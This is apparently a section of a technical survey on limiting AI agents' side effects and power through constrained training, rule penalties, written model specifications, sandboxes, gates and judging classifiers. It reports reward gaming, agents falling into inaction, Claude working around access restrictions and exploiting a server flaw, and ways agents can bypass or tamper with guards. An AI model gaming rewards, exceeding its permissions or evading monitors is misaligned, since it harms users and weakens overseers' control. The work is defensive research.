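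In one of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks, a boat is meant to complete laps of a small course and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using these points as the reward. The models soon learned to step back and forth over a single arrow and kept doing so. Their reward levelled off at about 22, although Çağatan and Zhao estimated that about 50 was possible. Completing laps was the best policy, but the models never did this during training, so it could not be reinforced. In a different task, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same outcome.

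An impact penalty could have the same problem. At λ = 12, the best choice on the server is A, which scores 4.8 points. But an agent that has tried only B, C and doing nothing will settle on B, which scores 4.

The AUP experiments in SafeLife show a milder gap between the objective and the learned behaviour. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually because an agent that faces the full penalty too early may settle into doing nothing before it adapts. Two agents can thus finish training under the same objective but behave differently because of the order in which they learned. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must always reduce reward. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of optimal policies but need not be true of learned ones. In two of their four tasks, the agents with the penalty received more reward than those without it, so the gap worked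 in the designers' favour.

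## Constraints, penalties on specific actions and written rules in training

An agent that faces an impact penalty can cause more impact whenever the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty. Developers who would rather cap impact can use constrained reinforcement learning, which measures impact separately from reward and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping impact within a set limit.

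The formal version is called a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function C, which scores whatever the developers want to limit, and a budget d. Let J_R(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect, and J_C(π) the total cost, both with later amounts discounted as before. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A budget is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it doesn't depend on the size of the reward. If someone doubled every reward on the server, the useful range for λ would move from 10–60 to 20–120, but a budget of 0.3 units of impact would allow the same amount of impact as before. Developers can also set several budgets, perhaps one for lost files and another for new access.

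Designers still have to choose the right cost, C. If C counted only lost files, taking the administrator credential would add nothing to C and would fit within any budget.

### How the Lagrangian method sets the weight

Most training algorithms can only push up a single number. The Lagrangian method therefore turns the budget back into a penalty, and adjusts the weight of the penalty as training goes on:

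L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task many times with its current policy.
2. The algorithm averages the cost of these attempts to estimate J_C.
3. It updates the weight to λ + η(J_C − d), or to zero if that would be negative. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.
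4. It adjusts the policy to earn more reward minus λ times cost.

The number η sets how fast the weight changes. Overman and Bayati's rule for updating λ at deployment has the same form, but here λ is not used after training ends.

We can apply this to the server example, using the impact figures from the AUP example as costs: 0 for doing nothing, 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C. Let d be 0.3 and η be 5, and suppose the agent starts with λ at zero and chooses B. B is 0.2 over budget, so λ rises by 1 at each update. Once λ passes 10, A scores higher than B. The agent switches to A, which is 0.2 under budget, so λ starts to fall by 1 at each update. From then on, λ stays close to 10 and the agent alternates between A and B.

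### A satisfied budget that destroys the archive half the time

The alternation reflects the true solution, which is a mixture. An agent that chooses at random can spend the whole budget in several ways:

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.1 | 6 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.3 | 8 |
| A three times in four, C once in four | 0.3 | 7 |
| B three times in five, otherwise nothing | 0.3 | 6 |
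| C once in three, otherwise nothing | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The best policy mixes A and B equally. It meets the constraint exactly, and it destroys the colleague's archive in half of all runs.

The final value of λ, called the matching multiplier, is 10. At that weight, A is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and B is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent has no preference between them. The multiplier is also the rate at which reward increases as the budget d is loosened, so raising d by 0.01 would let the agent earn another 0.1 of reward.

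If the agent had to make the same choice every time, a budget of 0.3 would lead it to choose A. But language models usually pick their next words partly at random, so they can easily produce a mixture of the two. The alternation is also a problem because a developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a model that nearly always chooses B, even if the agent meets the budget on average over training.

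Averaging causes the problem, because the 0.2 of the budget that each run of A leaves unused offsets a run of B. This is reasonable for quantities that add up, such as electricity or computing time, but it makes no sense when the harm is losing the only copy of ten years' work.

### Limits on every run or every action

Developers could instead cap the cost of every run at 0.3. This rules out B, so the agent always chooses A and the expected reward falls from 8 to 6. A softer version allows a small share of runs to exceed the cap. If that share is one in a hundred, the expected reward is 6.04 and the agent deletes the archive once in a hundred runs.

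A limit on every action rules out a single large step but allows many small ones. Suppose the agent can delete the archive in ten parts, and each deletion counts as 0.04 against a limit of 0.3 per action. Every deletion is well within the limit, but together they remove the whole archive. A limit on every run has the same weakness over a longer period, because an agent that stays just inside it every day can do a lot of damage in a year. Developers would probably want limits on each action, each run and some longer period.

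Training can't fully deliver any of these. The algorithm uses a finite number of attempts to estimate how much the policy violates the constraints, so if a policy destroys an archive once in 10,000 runs, a thousand attempts will probably not reveal it. The policy also still chooses actions by probability, and few of those probabilities are exactly zero. The next section describes a program outside the model that checks each action and doesn't need to estimate anything.

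### Penalties on actions that a program can check

If a program can recognise a bad action, developers can also use that program in training. Li and Shi (2026) did this in *RLVP*, which is aimed at agents that act on people's behalf, for example by phoning a bank about a disputed bill. Such an agent might get the bill corrected by calling outside business hours, or by calling repeatedly when nobody answers. A reward for the result gives the agent no reason to avoid such shortcuts, and may encourage them because they often work.

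Li and Shi mainly argue that mistakes are much easier to verify than progress. A program can check whether an agent read a file before overwriting it, but it can't easily check whether the agent is getting closer to settling a dispute.

The method builds on group-relative training, a common way to train language-model agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose four attempts at clearing the server all succeed and earn 1 point each. None is above average, so the agent learns nothing, even if one attempt deleted an archive. If the deletion is penalized by 1 point, the average drops to 0.75. The careless attempt is now 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above, so the agent can learn from the difference. A penalty can also separate the attempts when they all fail, which is common early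 in training.

Li and Shi use separate reward channels for the outcome and for the actions that lead to it. In the action channel, a rule engine (a fixed program) checks each action and the state just before it. The engine subtracts λ from the score of an action that breaks a rule and adds β to the score of one that meets an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. Both adjustments apply only to the words of the command that triggered them. The algorithm rescales each channel separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward doesn't outweigh the rarer penalties.

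The owner check on the server could serve as a rule engine of this kind if it allowed the deletion and then lowered the agent's score.

On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome learned to do the work but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with both channels had almost no episodes with violations, and their success rate stayed high, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

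Li and Shi then moved to TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types real commands into an isolated computer. The rule engine flagged destructive commands, such as ones that erase directories or drop a database. These are the averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters:

| | Outcome and penalties | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
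| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

Violations fell nearly sixfold while the agent took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop was not due to the agent becoming passive. The difference in tasks solved is within the noise.

But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, and an agent that rarely succeeds gives up little by being careful. The server agent, by contrast, earns 4 more points if it chooses B and deletes the archive. The TerminalBench results therefore provide little evidence about whether the penalty would still reduce violations when breaking a rule earns substantially more reward. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist at higher success rates, and name a test on a more capable model as an important next step. A rate of 0.66 also means about two violations in every three episodes, which is a lot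 if the violations are irreversible.

### The inaction trap

The server agent in the last section did nothing once λ passed 60. Li and Shi saw a similar collapse when they trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems and subtracted points for each proof step that caused an error. With no reward for success, performance fell to zero in all three runs, because the model could most reliably avoid errors by not trying. When they added credit for progress, two of the three runs still collapsed, but the third reached a perfect score.

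They call this the inaction trap, and they drew up four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress. An agent that loses points for unproductive steps can avoid the loss by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act, and use the penalty only to steer it.
3. Pair each penalty with credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do instead. Without the credit, agents learned more slowly and less reliably.
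4. Make sure that the agent can find the compliant behaviour, and that it can't game the check.

The fourth rule addresses a problem raised at the end of the last section, that an agent that has never tried A can't learn to prefer it. In one of Li and Shi's tasks, the agent could change a protected file only if it first read an access file and then requested access. Otherwise the change appeared to succeed but had no effect. No agent trained on rewards alone discovered this sequence, even when the prompt contained the rule. After a single demonstration, the agent solved new cases perfectly. Li and Shi's full method therefore begins training with a few scripted examples of good behaviour. Once the agent complies, they phase out the penalties and credits, and after that the restraint depends on what the model has already learned.

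In a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent into the inaction trap within a few rounds of training, and it stopped making risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this collapse. But on average even these rules never did better than the outcome reward alone, because the hard part was working out which change the customer wanted. A rule that a program can check may therefore still be a bad one to train on, since it also has to leave the agent a productive way to continue.

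Li and Shi list further limitations. Their results on the inaction trap varied widely between runs of the larger model, they have not yet tested the method on a deployed agent, and they wrote the penalties by hand. The last limitation may matter less than it seems, because on one set of file-handling tasks, training was almost as efficient when they replaced the hand-written rules with three general ones, based on whether each tool observes, changes or verifies something, or ends the task.

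Even general rules cover only the kinds of action that somebody thought to label, a limitation that impact penalties were meant to remove. A rule against reading the administrator credential would cover C but not D, the choice that nobody foresaw. AUP could in principle penalize D, but only if someone can estimate what the agent would be able to do afterwards. For known dangers, a checkable rule is more precise than an impact penalty and takes much less effort.

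### Using a model as the judge

Whether an AI should hold back sometimes depends on facts that no simple program can look up, such as whether a colleague still needs an archive. A language model could judge such cases during training, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed.

Li and Shi had a model with 1.7 billion parameters judge its own behaviour in customer-service tasks. It caught every violation that the rule engine caught, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. But agents trained with its judgements as reward committed 0.94 violations per episode and solved no tasks, while those trained on the rule engine committed 0.38 and solved a third on average. That average covers three runs with a very wide spread, consistent with one complete success and two complete failures. Li and Shi attribute the judge's failure as a source of reward to the 6% of its reports that were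 false. They conclude that a learned judge doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can learn to game the judge instead.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, had more success by asking the judge an easier question. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent makes a plan, can reason about the plan's safety, and then either acts or refuses. It attempts each task four times, and a language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the one that is safer and more appropriate. An attempt gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for a tie, up to 3. It can get up to 2 more points for a correctly formatted record, and it loses points for long-winded turns.

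MOSAIC's effects varied by model. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out harmful requests from 0.18 to 0.09. Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed 85% of harmless tasks on one benchmark, up from 44%. Phi-4, which had been refusing too much, refused 56% fewer harmless tasks after training but became somewhat less safe.

These results are compatible with Li and Shi's. A small model that penalizes itself is a weak judge, and comparing two attempts doesn't require a fixed standard of what is acceptable. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, comparing attempts gave better results on most safety measures than having a judge label them one at a time. But most of the tests concern harmful requests, hidden instructions and leaks of private information. On the server, the request is harmless and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out.

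### Training from written rules

The largest developers now write long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use those documents in training. Anthropic's document for its Claude models is called a constitution, and OpenAI's for its GPT models is called the Model Spec.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data, which are examples written by a model, and to rank responses. One such example might show an agent that finds a colleague's archive on a full server and asks before it deletes anything. To rank responses, a model can use the constitution to compare several answers to the same request, and training then makes the preferred ones more likely. This ranking resembles MOSAIC more than RLVP because it relies on judgement at every step. That judgement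 lets it cover matters such as a customer's intentions, which Li and Shi's rule engine could not handle.

The restraint that results is a trained limit, so nothing outside the model enforces it, and later training might weaken it.

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Azar describes a shift from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. A hard constraint suits an act that is almost never right. But users often want a model to delete files or use credentials, so restraint there has to come mostly from the model's judgement about the case. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

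OpenAI relies more on explicit rules and on a ranking of who may change them, which it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this framework also covers incomplete instructions, where an agent has to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its real-world side effects. "Free some space on the server" is one such instruction.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) already listed controlling side effects, staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty as ways to reduce the damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found several changes relevant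 to influence.

"Control and communicate side effects" used to be a root-level principle, the highest kind, which comes only from the Model Spec itself. It is now a weaker, user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this, but mentions the view of an AI model, Claude Opus, that the change makes little practical difference because users could already do much the same. It might matter more on a shared server, where the user who tells the agent not to worry about side effects may not be the person who loses the archive. The agent would then have to fall back on the more general aim of minimising harm.

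Under a new passage, the model should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This addresses, in plain language, Armstrong's subagent problem, in which a robot avoided its penalty by building a second robot to take the power. The idea is hard to express in a formula for AUP, but a person can write it in one sentence. The hard part is then training a model to recognise when it is about to act indirectly.

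OpenAI also wants the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. This expectation limits power more directly than a rule about side effects, since an agent could use wide access to stop people from correcting it. The expectation would apply to C on the server if the credential also let the agent switch off its own monitoring.

Another root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without such a rule, a model might delete the archive because it mistook the server for a test environment. Mowshowitz finds it odd that OpenAI mentions only side effects, and thinks the rule should cover all of an action's effects.

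### How closely models follow the rules

Neither company says that its models always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and says it will report the differences in publications such as its system cards, which it releases with each new model.

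Anthropic has also begun to publish more reports between releases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that the company found during testing and its own use of Claude:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
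- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- getting around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the cases involved US federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

Three of the four resemble C more than B, because Claude gained access that nobody had granted it. In the last two, some restriction was already in place, but neither it nor Claude's training was enough to stop Claude.

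We can't tell from a list of incidents how often Claude does such things, because the list leaves out the tasks on which Claude behaved well. To compare written rules with a method like RLVP, we would need the number of destructive or unauthorised actions per task, measured on tasks where such actions bring some advantage. We would also need the share of tasks completed, since a model that does nothing commits no violations.

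## Runtime limits that follow fixed rules: sandboxes, permissions and caps

Training can make a destructive action rare but can seldom rule it out. A fixed-rule guard can refuse the action every time, however strongly the agent is inclined to take it. Whether it does depends on how people build the guard and where they place it, a problem that computer security researchers have worked on for more than fifty years.

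### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) considered the main danger to be a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. A barrier around the machine would not stop someone who already had access, so Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. An AI agent that can run commands has much the same freedom as the malicious user, even if it isn't malicious.

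Anderson set three requirements:

- The users and programs under the monitor's control must be unable to tamper with it.
- The monitor must check every access, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

One Honeywell system of the time failed on all three. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but stopped enforcing this limit whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the monitor, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several teams of testers had also broken into the system. Anderson noted that a failed break-in would have proved little, because the testers might have missed a flaw.

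Fixed runtime limits are attractive for AI because their guarantee doesn't depend on the model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitored agent keeps to a written set of rules whatever actions it proposes. The proof assumes only that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor interprets each one correctly, though making those assumptions hold is most of the difficulty in practice.

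### Sandboxes, credentials, caps and shields

A sandbox is an isolated environment that gives an agent access to only selected files, network connections and system functions. It limits both power and side effects, since the agent can't use or damage what it can't reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send private files to an attacker, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

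On the shared server, a sandbox might contain only the agent's own temporary files. The agent then couldn't do B (delete the colleague's archive) or C (take the administrator credential). It also couldn't tell anyone what else was filling the disk. A sandboxed agent can still do harm. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that an agent with permission to change a project's files can still damage that project, and that an agent with any outside connection can leak whatever it can read.

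Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access that its job requires. It limits power directly, because an agent without the administrator credential can't control the server, whatever it plans to do. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) takes the idea further for cloud systems. The agent holds no standing credential, and a separate broker carries out the actions that pass its checks. The cloud services reject every credential except the broker's, so the agent can't bypass the broker.

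A spending cap limits the total resources an agent can use, and a rate limit controls how much it can do in a given time. Both limit accumulated effects, so the guard has to keep a record of earlier actions. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released a rule language called Dogwood for this purpose in 2026. Its rules can depend on what the agent has already done, which AWS's earlier language, Cedar, did not allow (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026).

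In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a reference monitor is called a shield. It sits between the learning agent and its environment and blocks unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), designers write a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen, and supply a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm builds the shield from this rule and model. The shield works with any learning algorithm, and agents also learned better with it in most of the experiments.

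A shield can use its model of the environment to rule out actions that are harmless in themselves but leave no safe way to continue. Suppose the server agent has to move a database, and stopping halfway would corrupt it. A rule that checks only the current step would let the move begin and then block it when the disk filled up. A shield that could predict disk use would prevent the move from starting. However, a shield limits only the side effects its designers described, and somebody has to supply the model, which is feasible for a small simulated world but much harder for a server on which an agent can run any command.

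*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard developed at Google DeepMind that runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system instead of predicting what the command will do. The guard records what the command does and holds back its network requests. If everything complies with the rules, the guard applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

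### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate is a guard that decides on each action before it takes effect. Ray (2026) concludes in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate can stop every violation without ever interfering with behaviour that follows the rule for exactly those rules whose violation shows at a definite step and whose state the gate can track.

A payment cap is such a rule. Suppose an agent may pay each recipient at most $500 a day. The gate keeps a counter for every recipient k and day w, and allows a payment of v dollars only if

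spent(k, w) + v ≤ 500

An allowed payment adds v to the counter, and a blocked one leaves it alone.

| Day | Proposed payment | Counter before | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $300 to Ana | 0 | Allow | 300 |
| Monday | $250 to Ana | 300 | Block (total would be 550) | 300 |
| Monday | $250 to Ben | 0 | Allow | 250 |
| Monday | $200 to Ana | 300 | Allow | 500 |
| Tuesday | $500 to Ana | 0 | Allow | 500 |

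To check a cap of $500 per recipient per day, a system only has to store each recipient's total for that day. It can detect a violation at the payment that takes a total above $500. An agent could still spend $50,000 in a day by paying 100 people $500 each, so an operator who cares about overall spending needs a second counter.

Suppose the rule is "every payment is eventually confirmed", where the recipient confirms after the money arrives and nobody can reverse a payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the recipient would have confirmed. Waiting after a payment can't show that the rule was broken, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later.

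Ray's proof generalises this to any rule that an agent can break only over an endless run, never at a particular step. At every point, the run could still turn into acceptable behaviour, so a gate that never interferes with acceptable behaviour must allow each step, and therefore the whole violation.

A guard can't enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, because here the recipient confirms only after getting the money. Tether can hold file changes because they can wait. When an action can't wait, designers have to find a similar rule that a gate can enforce. For payments, "No new payment until the recipient has confirmed the last one" would limit the loss to one unconfirmed payment. On the server, a gate can require a backup before each deletion, though it can't ensure that someone eventually restores every file people turn out to need.

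The state can include more than a running total. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent may read a company's confidential inventory and upload a status report, but must not upload the inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because it labels the inventory "sensitive" and applies that label to every copy.

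More expressive rules are harder to check for mistakes. Ray proved that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, and rules can test whether they are at zero, no program can always work out whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Caps and quotas avoid this problem when their counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. AWS says its own controls can work at scale only if people find the rules easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

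The theorem also assumes that the facts a rule refers to are already known. Some of these facts, such as whether an email contains personal information, require judgement, and Ray's experiments with fallible judges found errors in both directions.

### Three rules on the server

Suppose the agent's temporary files take up 20 GB and the colleague's archive takes up 15 GB. A then frees 20 GB, and B and C free 35 GB each. The operator is considering three rules.

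| Rule | A: own files | B: own files and the archive | C: administrator credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only files that the agent's account owns | Allowed | Archive deletion blocked | Does not stop the agent taking the credential |
| No access to the administrator credential | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Delete at most 100 GB a day | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The ownership and credential rules together leave only A. The credential rule also protects the ownership rule, since an administrator can usually switch off the program that checks owners. An agent that succeeded at C could therefore break Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor.

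The daily limit stops neither B nor C, because 35 GB is well under 100 GB and taking a credential deletes nothing. No other limit would fix this, because gigabytes are a poor measure of harm here. A limit that saved the archive would have to be under 15 GB, and it would also stop the agent from deleting its own 20 GB of temporary files in one day.

A rate limit can slow down an agent that goes badly wrong. Under a limit of 100 GB a day, an agent that set out to delete 1,000 GB would need ten calendar days. In that time someone could notice the missing files, stop the agent and restore the early losses from a backup. The daily reset weakens this protection slightly, because the agent could delete 200 GB in the few minutes on either side of midnight. The extra time helps only if someone is watching and the harm builds up gradually. If the worst thing the agent could do is a single action within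 the limit, the limit doesn't delay it.

### Which actions runtime controls check

These rules apply only to actions that reach the guard. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) measured how many do. They identified 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, then built eight set-ups, one with no control and seven with controls in different positions. In each, they replayed the same 15 actions through an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Seven of the actions were calls to tool servers, programs that carry out requests for the agent. The other eight acted more directly, for example by writing a file, starting a process or opening a network connection.

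A sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what really happened. This let Toyoda and colleagues classify each action as checked by the control, bypassing it, or prevented by another barrier, such as a network block.

| Position of the control | Tool calls over the network | Tool calls on the same machine | Eight direct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of the tools | Checked | Bypassed | All bypassed |
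| Gateway, with other network traffic blocked | Checked | Bypassed | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | Checked | Checked | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Inside the harness (three versions) | Checked | Checked | All bypassed |
| In the kernel | Bypassed | Bypassed | 7 checked, 1 bypassed |

None of these set-ups meets Anderson's requirement to check every access. One of the three harness versions also had a gateway in front of it, but the gateway did not extend the checks to any more actions. The kernel and harness controls complement each other much better, and together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

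Harness and kernel controls also receive different information. Two of the three harness versions receive the tool name, the details of the request and its session, while the third receives only the values passed to the tool. A kernel control receives information about the file and the process, but not the tool call or session they belong to. It could enforce the ownership rule on the server, but not a rule that depends on which user asked for the deletion.

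The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 routes. For the rest, Toyoda and colleagues relied on analysis, and concluded that five routes escape every control placed outside the kernel. An action also counted as "checked" if it reached the control, even though the control might then have made the wrong decision. Even so, the results are a warning to anyone who relies on a gateway alone. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* recommends setting limits at its gateway because every call passes through it. But AWS says elsewhere that enforcement covers the tool traffic operators route through the gateway, and an agent that can run commands may have other ways to act.

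The more thorough remedy is to remove the routes that bypass the monitor. *Kairos* (2026) places the agent in an isolation layer whose only way in or out passes through the monitor, so coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is narrower. According to Anthropic's documentation, it confines commands but not the agent's file tools or tool servers, though operators can restrict those too by isolating the whole program.

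### Tampering, bad data and the wrong rules

Complete coverage helps little if the agent can switch off the guard. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own product, a gate that runs on the same machine as the agent. They write that it only partly meets Anderson's requirement on tampering, because an agent that can run commands on that machine could change the settings that install the gate. Their tamper-evident log would reveal later changes to the record of past decisions, but it can't keep the gate running.

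The data behind a rule needs the same protection. If an agent can change the clock, it can start a new day whenever it reaches its daily payment cap. The ownership rule works only if each file has the right owner on record. Tether's labels can follow the inventory information only if somebody has labelled it as sensitive. He and Yu (2026) state in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* that their gate's guarantee assumes that every change passes through the gate and that the information the gate uses is complete.

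People also make mistakes when they write rules. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether with 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that the combination has seven general properties. One is that secret data never leaves the local network in any run the rules allow. This is a good way to find rules that undermine each other, but the proof holds in practice only if Tether describes each command correctly. When they had another AI agent attack an early version, 40% of the attacks succeeded. They traced the failures to gaps in how Tether recorded commands, fixed them, and got the rate down to zero two versions later.

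Even a correct rule may leave out what people care about. In tests, Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs classed as within its scope. But Sistla and colleagues judged that about 22% of the runs in one benchmark and 28% in the other were beyond any formal monitor, because recognizing what the agent was doing would require understanding the content. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program can put harmful code into it, and file-access rules apply to this edit as they would to any other.

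Conversely, an action can be harmless in general but unacceptable to a particular organisation. Taneja and Weber examined skills, which are published packages of instructions for agents. They found 705 that every automatic scanner had passed as clean but that told the agent to download a program and immediately run it. Many organisations forbid this, whoever the publisher is. (One publisher was responsible for 506 of the 705.) Fixed rules suit such cases because the operator can ban the action without deciding whether anyone meant harm.

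### The cost in usefulness and upkeep

A guard's miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. Measured by run rather than by action, Tether's false-block rate was 4.7% (74 of 1,590 harmless runs). In 57 of the 74, the agent had tried to change a protected file or contact an outside address that its task didn't mention, and an operator might be glad that Tether stopped it. The other 17, about 1% of harmless runs, were plainly mistakes. A broad search had opened secret files along with everything else, and Tether had to treat the agent as having read them.

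Harmful runs are rare in normal use, so most blocks can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one run in a thousand were harmful, Tether would stop that run and about 47 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate on new tasks could be higher than 4.7%, because Sistla and colleagues refined their rules by testing drafts on runs from the benchmarks.

*Kairos* argues that some of this loss is unavoidable. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user intended, which nobody can fully write down in advance. A guard that can only allow or block must therefore either block some good work or let some harm through. When it blocks an action, it should also notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as though the action had succeeded.

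These guards usually add little delay. He and Yu's gate adds a median of 12.4 milliseconds to each action, and Taneja and Weber's adds 67.6 milliseconds. Tether's method of recording commands was slow enough to hold up the experiments, though faster methods exist. A guard can save time if it replaces something more intrusive. According to TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems, Anthropic found in internal tests that sandboxing Claude Code cut its permission requests by 84%.

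Maintaining the rules may take more effort than any of this. Sistla and colleagues point out that practical rules for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Their own rules were the same for every task, but each task still needed its own lists of sensitive files and permitted addresses, and new tools may need new rules. To save effort, operators may be tempted to grant broad access once and leave it in place, which gives up much of the protection. Rules that are too strict also cause trouble. According to *Protection of Information*, a summary of classic security principles, people find ways around a protection that is too inconvenient to use.

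## Runtime limits that rely on judgement: classifiers and human approval

A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and copies may exist both on the user's machine and on a server the team shares. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. A program can look up who created each branch and when, but not whether the user meant these branches or only the ones on their own machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for exactly this deletion.

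Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on, includes a case where an agent deleted shared branches that the user wanted to keep. An operator could ban the deletion of shared branches, but that would also block users who want to delete them. To tell whether a user wants the deletion, a guard has to interpret what the user said, and it may get this wrong.

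### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Requests are often vague about what to do, what to do it to, or how far to go. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues built 69 kinds of software-operations task from real incidents and documented tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each, ranging from a fully explicit request to one that mentions only "the old one". Across five combinations of agent and model, agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Vagueness about the target contributed most to agents acting on the wrong object. Agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would spread widely.

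Even a precise request can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on who has permission. A customer-service agent may issue a refund while it holds a valid delegation, but not after someone revokes that delegation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts each of 50 operations into two permitted and two forbidden contexts, so any rule based only on the operation gets exactly half of the contexts wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently and disagreed on 14.

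A program can check permissions, though, if someone has recorded them as data. Jing and colleagues also gave three models 1,215 requests from access-control systems whose software computes the right answer. The best model got 99.1% right and the worst 69.4%, so a fixed-rule guard would have been better than all three. The errors of a guard that relies on judgement are worth accepting only when the permission exists solely in what people said or meant.

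### Miss rates and false-block rates

A guard's miss rate (forbidden actions allowed) and false-block rate (acceptable actions blocked) mean little unless they are read together, because a guard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, and one that allows everything has a false-block rate of zero. Many judges give each action a score for how likely it is to be forbidden, and the guard blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose a judge on the shared server scores 10 forbidden deletions and 100 acceptable ones, with these made-up results:

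| Threshold | Forbidden deletions allowed | Acceptable deletions blocked | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 30 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 70% | 0% |

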